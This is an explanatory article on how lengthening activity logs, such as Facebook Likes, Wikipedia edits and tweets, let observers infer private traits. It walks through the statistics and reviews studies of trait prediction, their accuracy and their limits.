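# How growing public activity logs reveal private traits

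## What activity logs are and how privacy loss is measured

An activity log is a dated record of what one account did on a site, such as the articles it edited or the comments it posted. Each entry is called a trace. Some logs are public. Wikipedia publishes its full edit history, and Facebook showed Likes publicly by default when researchers began to study them. Companies keep other logs to themselves, such as records of search queries and the sequence of links a visitor clicks, but they can analyse these in much the same way.

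Trait inference means guessing a fact about a person, such as gender or religion, from data that does not state it. In *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, Hinds and Joinson (2018) collected 327 studies that did this automatically, covering 14 traits. Of these studies, 241 covered gender, 157 covered age, and only eight covered religion.

Privacy loss is the increase in how well an observer can infer a person's traits as their activity log grows. This definition follows *Evolution of Privacy Loss in Wikipedia* (Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues, 2015), which tracked how well a statistical model could predict editors' gender, education and religion as their edit histories lengthened. It covers what someone could infer, whether or not anyone has tried, but not what happens to the person afterwards.

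### Recorded facts and predicted facts

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) distinguish the data a site records from what someone can predict from those data. Their example is a US retail chain that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and then sent them offers. Although the records did not state who was pregnant, a customer who had told nobody could receive vouchers for prenatal vitamins in the post.

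An edit log can likewise contain a direct statement of a trait or only evidence for predicting it. If an editor puts a badge on her user page declaring her religion, the log records the declaration, which may be false. If she only edits articles about mosques and Ottoman law, her religion has to be predicted from those interests, and the prediction could be wrong because she may well be an atheist historian. The distinction is less clear in free text, since a comment that mentions Friday prayers with the family comes close to stating the trait.

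A person can delete the badge, but a prediction has no single entry behind it to delete, because it may draw a little from each of hundreds of traces, some with no visible link to the trait. *AttriGuard* (2018), a paper about defending against trait inference, mentions an attack that infers a person's location from the total power their smartphone consumes.

### Learning from labelled users

A model learns what each trace implies from labelled users, people whose trait the observer already knows, often because they put it on a public profile. The observer fits the model to these users' logs and traits, then applies it to people who have not disclosed the trait. People who disclose a trait therefore help the observer guess it for those who do not. Security researchers call this an attribute inference attack, and Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, point out that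 it needs only public data. They list criminals, advertisers, data brokers, surveillance agencies and the social network itself among the possible attackers.

A common choice of model is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, present as a weighted sum turned into a probability. The observer first converts each log into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. One number might be a count of edits to mathematics articles; another might be 1 if the user Liked a certain page and 0 if she did not. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b:

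z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive weight counts towards the trait and a negative weight counts against it. The sum can be any number at all, so a second formula squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

P(trait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. The sum, z, is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the person has the trait divided by the probability that she does not. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labelled users as closely as possible.

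A model with many weights can fit its labelled users by picking up quirks of that particular sample. Researchers therefore keep some labelled users out of training as a test set, and count only the model's predictions for those users as results. Rizoiu and colleagues trained on two thirds of their labelled editors and tested on the remaining third. Kosinski and colleagues used cross-validation, which splits the labelled users into ten parts and uses each in turn to test a model trained on the other nine.

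Testing a model on held-out users does not correct for an unrepresentative sample of labelled users, though, because the test set comes from the same sample. Hinds and Joinson describe an experiment in which Cohen and Ruths classified the politics of three sets of Twitter accounts. Accuracy was 91% for US politicians, 84% for users who declared their politics in their profiles, and 68% for users who often tweeted about politics without declaring a side. Accuracy fell much further when they applied models trained on politicians to the undeclared users. Much of the earlier research had taken its labels from declared affiliation, so it probably overstated how accurate the method is. Rizoiu and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample may have a similar problem, because all the editors in it had volunteered the traits in question.

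### How weak traces add up

Most single traces are poor evidence. Suppose a site has two equally common groups of users, A and B, and a certain trace, such as an edit to a particular article, appears in the logs of 55% of group A and 45% of group B. Finding the trace in a stranger's log raises the probability that she belongs to A from 50% to 55%, and its absence lowers the probability to 45%, which hardly anyone would consider a breach of privacy.

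When there are many such traces, each one that points to A multiplies the odds of A by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each one that points to B divides the odds by the same amount. Two traces that point opposite ways cancel, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With ten more traces pointing to A than to B, the odds of A are (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 88%. With twenty more, the probability is about 98%.

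Logistic regression does the same calculation on a different scale. Gong and Liu score each trace 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. If each trace has a weight of 0.2, roughly the natural logarithm of 55/45, a lead of ten gives z = 2, which is again a probability of 88%.

It takes a fairly long log to build a lead of ten. Out of a hundred articles of this kind, a member of group A will on average have edited 55 and left 45 alone. Individual counts vary by chance, so sorting people by the balance over a hundred articles would still put about one person in six in the wrong group. Over a thousand articles, fewer than one person in a thousand would be misplaced.

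All of this assumes that the traces are independent, meaning that within each group, finding one trace does not change the chance of finding another. In real logs, traces are very often related. Someone who edits the article on a football club probably also edits the ones on its stadium and manager. If ten edits all come from a single interest, shared by 55% of A and 45% of B, then together they provide only as much evidence as one trace, and the probability that the person belongs to A is 55%.

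Models differ in how they handle repeated evidence. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) imagine adding the same feature twice. Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats all features as independent, counts both copies in full and overestimates the evidence. Logistic regression splits the weight between the copies, so its probability is about right. No method can get new information from a repeated trace, so an editor's hundredth edit about football adds almost nothing. Her first edit about midwifery may add a good deal.

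The probability also depends on the base rate, the share of the group that has the trait, which was 50% in the example. If only 5% of users belong to A, the same lead of ten raises the probability from 5% to about 28%, so a guess of "A" would still be wrong for most people with such a log.

### Scoring the guesses

Base rates also affect how to read a study's results. In an invented test set of 1,000 people, 700 have a trait. A model guesses that 700 people have the trait and is right about 560 of them. A second rule ignores the logs and labels everyone as having the trait.

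| | Model | Everyone gets the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the trait, guess is yes | 560 | 700 |
| Lacks the trait, guess is yes | 140 | 300 |
| Has the trait, guess is no | 140 | 0 |
| Lacks the trait, guess is no | 160 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F-measure | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right. Precision is the share of positive guesses that are right (560 of 700 for the model), and recall is the share of people with the trait that the model correctly identifies (also 560 of 700). The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be.

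The blind rule is nearly as accurate as the model and has a higher F-measure, although it uses no information about any individual. A more lopsided split makes accuracy even more misleading. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

Logistic regression produces probabilities, so someone also has to choose the threshold above which a probability counts as a yes. Raising the threshold usually means fewer positive guesses and better precision, but lower recall. An attacker who doesn't need an answer about everyone can accept lower recall and guess only when confident. Gong and Liu correctly inferred cities where users had lived for 57% of the users they tested. When they guessed for only half of the users, selected by the method's confidence, they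 were correct for over 90% of that half.

The break-even point is the value of precision and recall at the threshold where they are equal. They are equal when the number of positive guesses matches the number of people with the trait, as in the model's column, where the value is 0.80. A random ranking would score about 0.70 there, because about 70% of any 700 people picked at random have the trait, so the model does ten points better than random. If the trait of interest is instead the one the other 300 people have, the same guesses get 160 of the 300 right, which gives a break-even point of 0.53 against a base rate of 0.30. Someone who saw only the 0.80 and the 0.53 would think they came from a strong model and a weak one.

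AUC, or "area under the curve", avoids this problem. It is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The rule that gives everyone the same label also scores 0.5, because it ranks nobody above anybody else. AUC needs no threshold and does not change merely because a trait becomes rarer, so it suits tracking one trait over several years.

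AUC is easy to misread, though. Kosinski and colleagues report results as percentages of "cases", but each case is a pair of people, one from each group. In practice, an observer seldom has such a pair to sort. If one person in a hundred has a trait, a crowd of 1,000 will contain about ten people with it. A model with an AUC of about 0.9 might find eight of them but also flag about 170 of the other 990 people, so fewer than one in twenty of the people it flagged would have the trait.

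### Longer logs, more labelled users, better models

A guess about a person can improve because her log grows, because the model learns from more labelled users, or because someone builds a better model. The arithmetic of adding up weak traces describes the effect of a longer log, which is the only one of these changes she can stop, by no longer using the site.

More labelled users help because the observer has to estimate the 55% and 45% figures from them. With 20 labelled users from each group, chance alone would make the trace seem to point to the wrong group about one time in five. With 2,000 from each group, that would almost never happen. Better estimates improve the observer's guess about a person even if that person's log has not changed.

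Gong and Liu provide a fairly clear example of how a better model can infer traits more precisely. Earlier attacks on social network users relied on either their friends or their behaviour, such as the apps they reviewed. Gong and Liu used both, on data from 1.1 million users of Google+ and Google Play. Their method starts with a fixed number of votes at the target, spreads them across users who share friends, behaviour or traits with the target, and lets each of those users vote for the traits on their own profiles. Its precision was over 20% higher than that of the friend-based attacks and around 100% higher than that of the behaviour-based ones. Part of that gain could come from the extra data, but the results got worse when Gong and Liu just joined the two kinds of data into one list of features, so the way the model combined them must have mattered a great deal.

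On a live site, users keep posting while newcomers arrive with traits on their profiles and methods improve, so a rise in AUC from one year to the next could have any of these causes. To isolate the effect of longer logs, a study has to keep the method and the set of people fixed while the histories grow. Rizoiu and colleagues did this with editors who were active in early 2007, and also ran the same predictions on a population that newcomers could join. Even a fixed group does not completely isolate the effect of one person's own log, because the labelled users' logs grow along with hers.

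## Facebook Likes: accuracy as the number of Likes grows

Facebook users click the Like button to show approval of a band, a shop, a film or a friend's photo, and each click adds an entry to their activity log. Kosinski and colleagues published their study of Likes in 2013, when Likes were still public by default. In one part of the study, they varied the number of Likes while keeping the people and the method the same, which came close to isolating the effect of a longer log.

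### From a table of Likes to a prediction

The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that co-author Stillwell owned. Volunteers took psychological tests and let the researchers see their profiles and Likes. The sample contained 58,466 people in the United States and 55,814 different Likes. People had about 170 Likes on average, but the median was only 68, so a minority with very long lists pulled the average up.

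Kosinski and colleagues arranged the data in a table with one row for each person and one column for each Like. A cell contained 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 otherwise. The table had over three billion cells, and only about 0.3% of them contained a 1.

A model with a separate weight for every column would have picked up quirks of the sample, especially for traits with only a few hundred labelled users. The researchers therefore compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, a method that finds sets of Likes that tend to occur together. It writes the table, M, as a product of three others:

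M ≈ UΣVᵀ

Each row of U describes a person, each row of V describes a Like, and Σ lists how large each pattern is. Keeping only the 100 largest patterns, or components, turns a person's 55,814 zeros and ones into 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀. One component might be high for people who Like several rappers and basketball players. The compression also removes much of the repeated evidence, since Likes for a football club and its stadium will mostly contribute to the same component.

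The last step was an ordinary regression on the components. For age, the formula was:

age = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

For traits with two categories, the researchers used logistic regression on the same numbers. They tested all the models with ten-fold cross-validation. They kept only 30 components for sexual orientation, drug use and whether a user's parents had stayed together, because fewer users had labels for these traits.

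### What the Likes predicted

Results for traits with two categories ranged from almost perfect ranking to little better than guessing.

| Groups compared | Source of the labels | Make-up of the sample | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African Americans and white Americans | Appearance in profile pictures | 14% and 73% | 0.95 |
| Men and women | Facebook profile | 62% women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | "Interested in" field of the profile | 4.3% gay | 0.88 |
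| Democrats and Republicans | Facebook profile | 65% liberal | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | Facebook profile | 90% Christian | 0.82 |
| Lesbian and straight women | "Interested in" field of the profile | 2.4% lesbian | 0.75 |
| Parents together until the user was 21, or separated | Survey | 56% together | 0.60 |

Prediction accuracy, measured by AUC, was between 0.65 and 0.73 for relationship status and for the use of alcohol, drugs and cigarettes. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that relationship status is harder to predict because it changes over time. Likes that people gave while single presumably stay on their accounts after they find a partner.

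The religion model only distinguished Christians from Muslims, so its 0.82 doesn't show how well it would identify an atheist or a Hindu. Calling everyone in that sample a Christian would have been right nine times in ten. The political labels are a little unclear, because the paper describes them as liberal and conservative in one place and as Democrat and Republican in another.

For numeric traits, the researchers reported the correlation, r, between predicted and actual values. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, and its square is the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. Age had the highest correlation, 0.75, so the predictions accounted for 56% of the variation in age. Among the psychological traits, the correlation was 0.43 for Openness (roughly, curiosity and interest in art and new ideas), 0.40 for Extraversion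 and 0.39 for intelligence. For the other personality traits and satisfaction with life, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.30.

Kosinski and colleagues point out that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between the Openness scores of people who took the same questionnaire twice. They conclude that Likes are about as informative on Openness as the test itself. This comparison somewhat overstates how informative Likes are, because the questionnaire had only 20 items for five traits, and a test that short gives noisy scores. In the standard theory of test scores, a perfect measure of Openness would correlate with such a test at about 0.71, the square root of 0.50, which is well above the 0.43 for Likes.

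Few predictions relied on Likes that plainly revealed the trait. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied more on popular Likes that were mildly associated with being gay, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Some of the strongest predictors had no apparent connection to the trait, such as "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Only 1,350 people had taken the intelligence test, and there were tens of thousands of Likes to search, so some of the odder links may well not hold up in a new sample.

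### Most of the men flagged as gay would be straight

The abstract by Kosinski and colleagues says that the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, so each case is a pair of men, one homosexual and one heterosexual, and the model tells which is which in 88% of pairs. It is not the percentage of individual men the model classifies correctly.

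Suppose an observer applies the model to 10,000 men, of whom 4.3%, or 430, are gay, as in the study. She picks a threshold that finds 80% of the gay men and wrongly flags 20% of the others. These rates are illustrative and don't come from the study, but an AUC of 0.88 allows almost exactly this trade-off if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The model then flags 344 gay men and 1,914 straight men, so only about 15% of the men it flags are gay.

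A stricter threshold helps, though perhaps less than hoped. With the same bell curves, an observer who wrongly flags 2% of the straight men will find about 35% of the gay men, which makes roughly 150 correct flags and 191 wrong ones.

Even at the looser threshold, a flagged man is about three and a half times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random, which could be enough for an advertiser. A wrong flag can be as dangerous for the man as a right one. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or life, and in this example the 1,914 straight men would face that threat too.

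It is also unclear how well the model works for men who hide their orientation. The study counted a man as gay if his profile listed an interest only in men, so men who hid theirs were either absent from the labelled users or labelled straight. Models of political affiliation were much less accurate for Twitter users who had not declared a side, and something similar could happen here.

### From one Like to 300

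Kosinski and colleagues tested how the number of Likes affects accuracy, using 500 users who had at least 300 Likes each. They predicted gender, age and Openness from random subsets of each user's Likes, from one Like up to 300. A single random Like gave a better prediction than guessing, and each further Like improved the prediction, but by less and less.

Each additional Like would improve accuracy less than the one before, even if every Like provided independent evidence. In the earlier example, each trace appears in the logs of 55% of group A and 45% of group B. An observer who checks 25 such traces can reach an AUC of about 0.76, and one who checks 100 can reach 0.92. Checking another 200 raises the AUC only to 0.99, because there is little room left for improvement. Real Likes provide overlapping evidence, so accuracy should level off sooner and at a lower level. Half of the people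 in the full sample had 68 Likes or fewer, and predictions for many of them would probably have improved noticeably with more Likes.

The test measures how accurate predictions from fifty randomly chosen Likes are on average. Because the Likes aren't taken in time order, it doesn't track anyone's privacy loss from year to year. Fifty Likes drawn from a list of 300 may span several years of changing tastes, while a newcomer's first fifty may all come from one evening of clicking on her friends' favourite bands.

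Marengo and Settanni (2024) used dated Likes in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*. In 2018 they collected Likes from Italian Facebook users who had also taken a ten-item personality test, and they kept the 601 people with at least ten years of Likes. They grouped the Liked pages into 20 topics and calculated, for each year, the correlation between the number of Likes on each topic and each trait. The correlations were weak. The strongest, between Conscientiousness and Likes for musicians and other entertainers, averaged about −0.15. Most stayed about the same over the decade, but Openness correlated more strongly with recent Likes than with old ones.

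If old Likes are about as informative as new ones, a random subset may be a fair substitute for a real history, at least for most personality traits. The evidence for this is indirect because Marengo and Settanni looked at each year separately and did not test predictions from the accumulated record.

They also found that conscientious people Like fewer pages, while people high in Openness Like more. The length of a log is therefore itself weak evidence of personality. The 500 users in the 2013 test all had at least 300 Likes, so their personalities probably differed somewhat from those of the rest of the sample.

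### How many Likes it takes to match a spouse

Correlations alone don't give much sense of how intrusive a prediction is. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model with people who knew the user. The sample was 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Facebook friends also described the volunteers on a questionnaire, and the model predicted the volunteers' scores from their Likes. The model's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments.

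According to the University of Cambridge, where Youyou worked, the model needed 10 Likes to judge a person better than a work colleague did, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The average Facebook user at the time had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

The Italian data show roughly how long it takes to build up such a list. A person with the average number of Likes each year would have passed 10 Likes in the first year of the data, 70 in the third, 150 in the fourth and 300 in the seventh. Heavy users inflate these averages, so most people would have taken longer.

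One of the paper's pre-publication reviewers later criticised the press coverage in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, a post on the website of Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests. One complaint is that the gap between the model and friends is small. If you consider yourself above the median on a trait, the reviewer says, your friends will agree 74.5% of the time and the model 78% of the time. These percentages match a rule of thumb, (1 + r)/2, that overstates both rates of agreement. For bell-shaped scores, the exact formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, gives about 66% and 69%. The gap is about three points either way, so the criticism seems fair.

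The reviewer also notes that friends' judgments and the model's Likes-based judgments captured largely different parts of a person's self-description. The friends' judgments still correlated with it at 0.42 after controlling for the model's, and the model's at 0.38 after controlling for the friends'. This suggests that a model with 300 Likes still misses some of what a spouse knows. That is little reassurance about privacy, however, since an observer with access to both the Likes and a friend willing to talk can combine the two sources.

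A more basic objection is that Likes are themselves self-reports, so the study only showed that what people say they like correlates with how they describe themselves. Youyou and colleagues partly answered this by finding that the model's judgments also predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' judgments did, and for some outcomes better than the person's own questionnaire scores. Besides, a person's opinion of herself can be private, and an observer who can predict it without asking has learned something she may not have wanted to share.

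### Income, and the wider record

Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, applied the same approach to income, which people are often unwilling to discuss. In early 2015 they recruited Americans through a paid survey panel, asked them what they had earned the year before, and collected their Likes and status updates. They excluded anyone who had fewer than 10 Likes or fewer than 500 words of updates, who failed an attention check, or whose Facebook ID appeared more than once. This left 2,623 people.

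The participants in Matz and colleagues' study had 822 Likes on average, nearly five times as many as the volunteers in the 2013 study. Matz and colleagues explain that Likes accumulate over the years and people rarely delete them. But a long log doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Likes alone predicted income with a correlation of only 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Status updates alone reached 0.41, and the two together reached 0.43. Income may be less closely related to the pages people Like, and the model had far fewer labelled users to learn from than the 2013 models of age and gender.

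How much an observer learns from a person's Likes also depends on what the observer already knows. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the typical income in the person's zip code together predicted income with a correlation of 0.42. Adding Likes left the correlation unchanged, while adding status updates raised it to 0.48. An employer with a candidate's full CV would thus learn almost nothing about the candidate's pay from Likes. A stranger who knew only the candidate's zip code would learn more, since adding Likes to the zip code raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.30.

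Likes are a small part of the research on trait inference. In the review by Hinds and Joinson, only two of the social media studies of gender used Facebook Likes, while 123 used language. Accuracy for gender often reached 80% or more. However, the 241 gender papers were not all independent tests, because 105 of them came from a series of annual workshops where teams worked on datasets that the organisers provided. Far fewer studies covered education (16) and income (13). Hinds and Joinson knew of no established way to grade the quality of machine-learning studies, so they used the ranking of the journal or conference, although a study in a good journal can still have a lopsided sample or a careless test.

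Careless testing could explain some of the spread in results on personality. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) mentions a neural network with reported accuracies of 89% to 94% on the five main traits. If this means sorting people into above and below the median, it would require a correlation of about 0.95 between predicted and measured scores, which is higher than the correlation usually found when the same person takes a personality questionnaire twice. The paper also summarises two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies and report far lower figures. One found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait. The other, Marengo and Montag's *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, found an average of about 0.3.

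Nobody seems to have repeated either of the two Likes studies on new data in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is a third, more sceptical meta-analysis, *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, by Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026). Across 41 studies, they estimate that digital records predict only about 5% of the variation in personality (a correlation of about 0.22), compared with 31% for Youyou and colleagues (a correlation of 0.56). Perla and colleagues found that reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorous a study was, and much less on the type of model or data. They also found that tailoring advertising to people's personalities had a negligible effect on their behaviour.

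This doesn't show that the two Likes studies were wrong. They had tens of thousands of labelled users, and a company with as many might well do better than the average of 41 studies. The 2015 study's longer questionnaire also gave the model a less noisy target, which probably accounts for part of its higher correlation. Still, 0.56 looks more like the top of the range than a typical result. The 5% estimate covers only personality, so it doesn't apply directly to predictions of gender, party or sexual orientation.

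### Who can still see Likes

An outsider would have trouble getting the data to repeat the 2013 study today. According to Mumbrella's *Did a short research paper just unlock Facebook's psychometric blackbox?*, Facebook made Likes private by default soon after the research came out. That claim may be wrong, because Mumbrella is a trade publication and the article misdates the study.

The change at X, formerly Twitter, is better documented. On 12 June 2024 the company hid the names of people who like a post from everyone except the post's author. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *When "Likers" Go Private*, examined whether users then liked posts more freely. They collected 154,122 posts by 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. Some were accounts that people might not want to be seen liking, such as those of politicians, extremists and OnlyFans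 performers. Likes for these accounts did not detectably rise compared with likes for singers, actors, gamers and technology influencers, or with reposts, which stayed public. In a separate survey, 203 users reported being only modestly more willing to like such posts in private.

X still has the complete log and can use it to rank posts. Users can also see who liked their own posts, so someone who posts often about politics or religion can collect a partial log of their followers' likes.

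Facebook users may not know how much of their activity others can see. In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) asked 195 users what they thought 18 of their privacy settings were, then showed them the real ones. Every participant was wrong about at least one, and many had expected their settings to be stricter than they were. Facebook had assigned each participant an average of 474 advertising topics, and an average of 441 companies had targeted each one with ads. Most participants had expected far lower numbers.

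## Twitter streams: revising a guess as each post arrives

In the experiments on Facebook Likes, the model received each person's list all at once. Someone watching a live account sees the posts one by one and can revise her guess after each. She also has to decide when the guess is good enough to act on.

In *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications*, Volkova, Coppersmith and Van Durme (2014) studied how to predict, as tweets arrive, whether an American Twitter user preferred the Democrats or the Republicans. Earlier models had relied on thousands of tweets per person, far more than most people had written. The researchers measured how few tweets were enough for a prediction and how long an observer would have to wait for them.

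### Updating the odds

The method is Bayes' rule, applied once for every post. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that the person is a Republican before the observer has read anything. Volkova and colleagues set the prior probability at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. For each post, the model compares how likely a Republican would be to write it with how likely a Democrat would be:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(post | Republican) / P(post | Democrat)

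The posterior odds after one post become the prior odds for the next. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability.

Most tweets are unique, so nobody can count how often Republicans write a particular one. The researchers instead used logistic regression to estimate, from the words of each tweet, the probability that its author is a Republican. If half of the training tweets come from each party, the odds that a Republican wrote the tweet equal the ratio in the formula.

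The observer also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 75%, she commits to "Republican" once the probability reaches 75%, which means odds of 3 to 1, and to "Democrat" once it falls to 25%. Until then she waits. Here are three invented posts by one user:

| Post | Evidence ratio | Odds after the post | Probability of Republican |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complains about the price of gas | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
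| Praises a public radio programme | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Shares a link from a gun-rights group | 8 | 6 | 86% |

The guess leans Republican after the first post and Democrat after the second. The third post raises the probability of Democrat above the observer's 75% threshold, so she commits to that guess. If her threshold were 95%, she would need odds of 19 to 1 and would still be waiting for more posts.

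Multiplication gives the same final odds in any order, so reading posts one at a time reveals no more than reading them together. But if the observer decides as soon as the odds reach a threshold, the order can change her decision. Suppose the threshold is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In the order shown, the three posts never reach it. If the gun-rights link comes first and the gas complaint second, the odds reach 12 to 1 after two posts. The observer then decides before she sees the radio post, which would have lowered the odds to 6 to 1.

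The result also depends on the prior. On a site where only 20% of users are Republicans, the same three posts give a probability of 60%, so the observer should wait for more posts. The method also sorts people who support neither party into one of the two. Later work, such as *Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017), tried to predict ideology in more than two categories.

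### An early guess or an accurate one

A higher threshold reduces errors but lengthens the wait. Suppose that each post points to the right party 55% of the time and to the wrong one 45% of the time, and that the posts are independent. The wait then grows as follows:

| Threshold | Lead needed | Average number of posts | Wrong commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 6 | 32 | 23% |
| 95% | 15 | 136 | 5% |
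| 99% | 23 | 226 | 1% |

An observer with a 95% threshold would wait about two weeks if the person posts ten times a day, but more than two and a half years if the person posts once a week.

These error rates hold only if the model's probabilities are right. Volkova and colleagues treated posts as independent and acknowledged that future models should not. Ten angry posts about one televised debate largely repeat the same evidence, so an observer who gives each one full weight may settle on a guess far too early.

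A test on 100 users suggests that short logs can also produce confident mistakes. The model classified each user from either five or 100 random tweets. With 100 tweets, it got more users right, and many of the doubtful cases had probabilities near 50%. With five tweets, it gave some Republicans a near-zero probability of being Republican, so a probability threshold would not have filtered out those errors.

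*Scientists can predict your age, gender, political party, even income* (2016), Northeastern University's report on a talk by Volkova, states that the words in just five tweets could reveal a person's age group or party. That may be true of some users, but the 2014 test gives little reason to trust a guess based on so few tweets.

### Hours for some users, months for others

Volkova and colleagues used three samples of Twitter users, with tweets mostly from around the 2012 presidential election. The table shows how long the model needed to classify 100 users from each party at what the paper calls a 75% accuracy level, except for regional Democrats, where the figure is for 80 users.

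| Sample | Users | Source of the labels | Own tweets: Republicans, Democrats | With contacts' tweets: Republicans, Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate followers | 1,031 | Followed only one party's candidates | 3.6 hours, 2.2 hours | 23 minutes, 10 minutes |
| Regional users | 270 | Stated a party in their Twitter biography | 12 weeks, 19 weeks | 1.2 weeks, 3.5 weeks |
| Directory users | 371 | Listed under a party in an online directory | 20 weeks, 8.9 weeks | 3.2 weeks, 1.1 weeks |

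The paper does not make clear whether 75% is the probability the model had assigned to its guess or the share of its guesses that were right. Either way, an observer who acted on guesses at that level could expect up to about one in four to be wrong.

The times for candidate followers are about 800 times shorter than for directory users. Volkova and colleagues attribute this to how often people tweet, but the comparison is uneven because a hundred candidate followers were only the quickest fifth of their party's sample, while a hundred directory users were more than half of theirs. Candidate followers also needed only a third to a half as many tweets, so they were probably more outspoken as well as more active.

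Regional users revealed less about their party. After 250 tweets, the average probability that the model assigned to the right party was about 90% for Republicans and 86% for Democrats. According to the abstract, predicting a user's party typically takes about 100 tweets. The paper also cites a figure that 85% of Twitter users post less than once a day, so they would take more than three months to post 100 tweets.

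The reported accuracies are harder to interpret. For candidates' followers, a conventional model that processed all of a user's tweets together was right 72% of the time, while the streaming model reached 99.5% with about half as many tweets per user. For regional users, the accuracies were 57% and 84%. The researchers credit the streaming approach, but updating in sequence cannot add information by itself. The two models also differed in how they represented words and in which tweets they trained on, and the paper does not explain how it scored the streaming guesses. Treating 99.5% as the chance of identifying an ordinary user's party would be misleading.

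The sample probably matters more than the method. VideoLectures' *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (2014), a summary of a talk on Cohen and Ruths's experiment, reports that accuracies in earlier work were nearly 30% higher than they would be for general Twitter users.

### What the posts of friends and contacts added

Volkova and colleagues also collected tweets from each user's contacts, such as followers, accounts the user followed, and people the user mentioned or retweeted. With the conventional model, using only the most useful contacts' tweets instead of the user's own raised accuracy from 72% to 75% for candidate followers and from 57% to 67% for regional users. The researchers suggest that many users write about politics only occasionally, so a sample of their contacts' tweets contains more political content.

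Five tweets from each of ten contacts gave better results than 50 from one contact, presumably because one person's tweets repeat much of the same evidence.

The result for candidate followers may be slightly inflated. The researchers labeled these users by whether they followed Barack Obama and Joe Biden or their Republican opponents, and drew contacts at random from the accounts each user followed. The paper does not mention removing the candidates from those contacts, and their tweets would reveal the label. Labels for the regional users came from their own biographies, so this problem does not explain their larger gain.

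When the streaming model used contacts' tweets along with the user's own, it reached the 75% level about five to thirteen times sooner. For candidate followers, it needed almost the same number of tweets, so the time saved came mainly from having more tweets per hour. Posting rarely therefore gives a user little protection if her contacts post often.

### Language models that keep a running profile

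A language model can do a similar job in words. It reads some posts, writes a description of the person, and revises it when more arrive. In *StreamProfileBench*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this task with over 120,000 posts by 7,451 users of five Chinese platforms, including Weibo and Xiaohongshu. The posts came from a 30-day period in June and July 2025.

At each step, the model receives the profile it wrote at the previous step and a new batch of posts, but not the earlier posts. A batch ends once the user has written a set amount, so batches are similar in length. The 5,661 users with at least two steps averaged fewer than three steps each, so the test covers short histories.

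Free-form profiles are hard to score automatically, so Wang and colleagues had the models predict which hashtags and similar interest markers would appear in the user's next batch. Each model picks from a list in which a quarter of the tags are right, and it must pick exactly as many tags as there are right ones. The wrong options include tags the user had stopped using, tags on related subjects, trending tags and random ones. Picking at random finds about 24% of the right tags.

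| Model | Right tags found | Returning tags found | New tags found | Dropped tags wrongly picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 43% | 68% | 33% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 71% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 82% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 71% | 12% | 72% |

The models mostly predicted that people would return to earlier interests. They identified returning interests far more often than new ones, and their most common mistake was to pick an interest the user had dropped. Yet only about 24% of the correct tags were ones the user had used before. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are not an upper limit.

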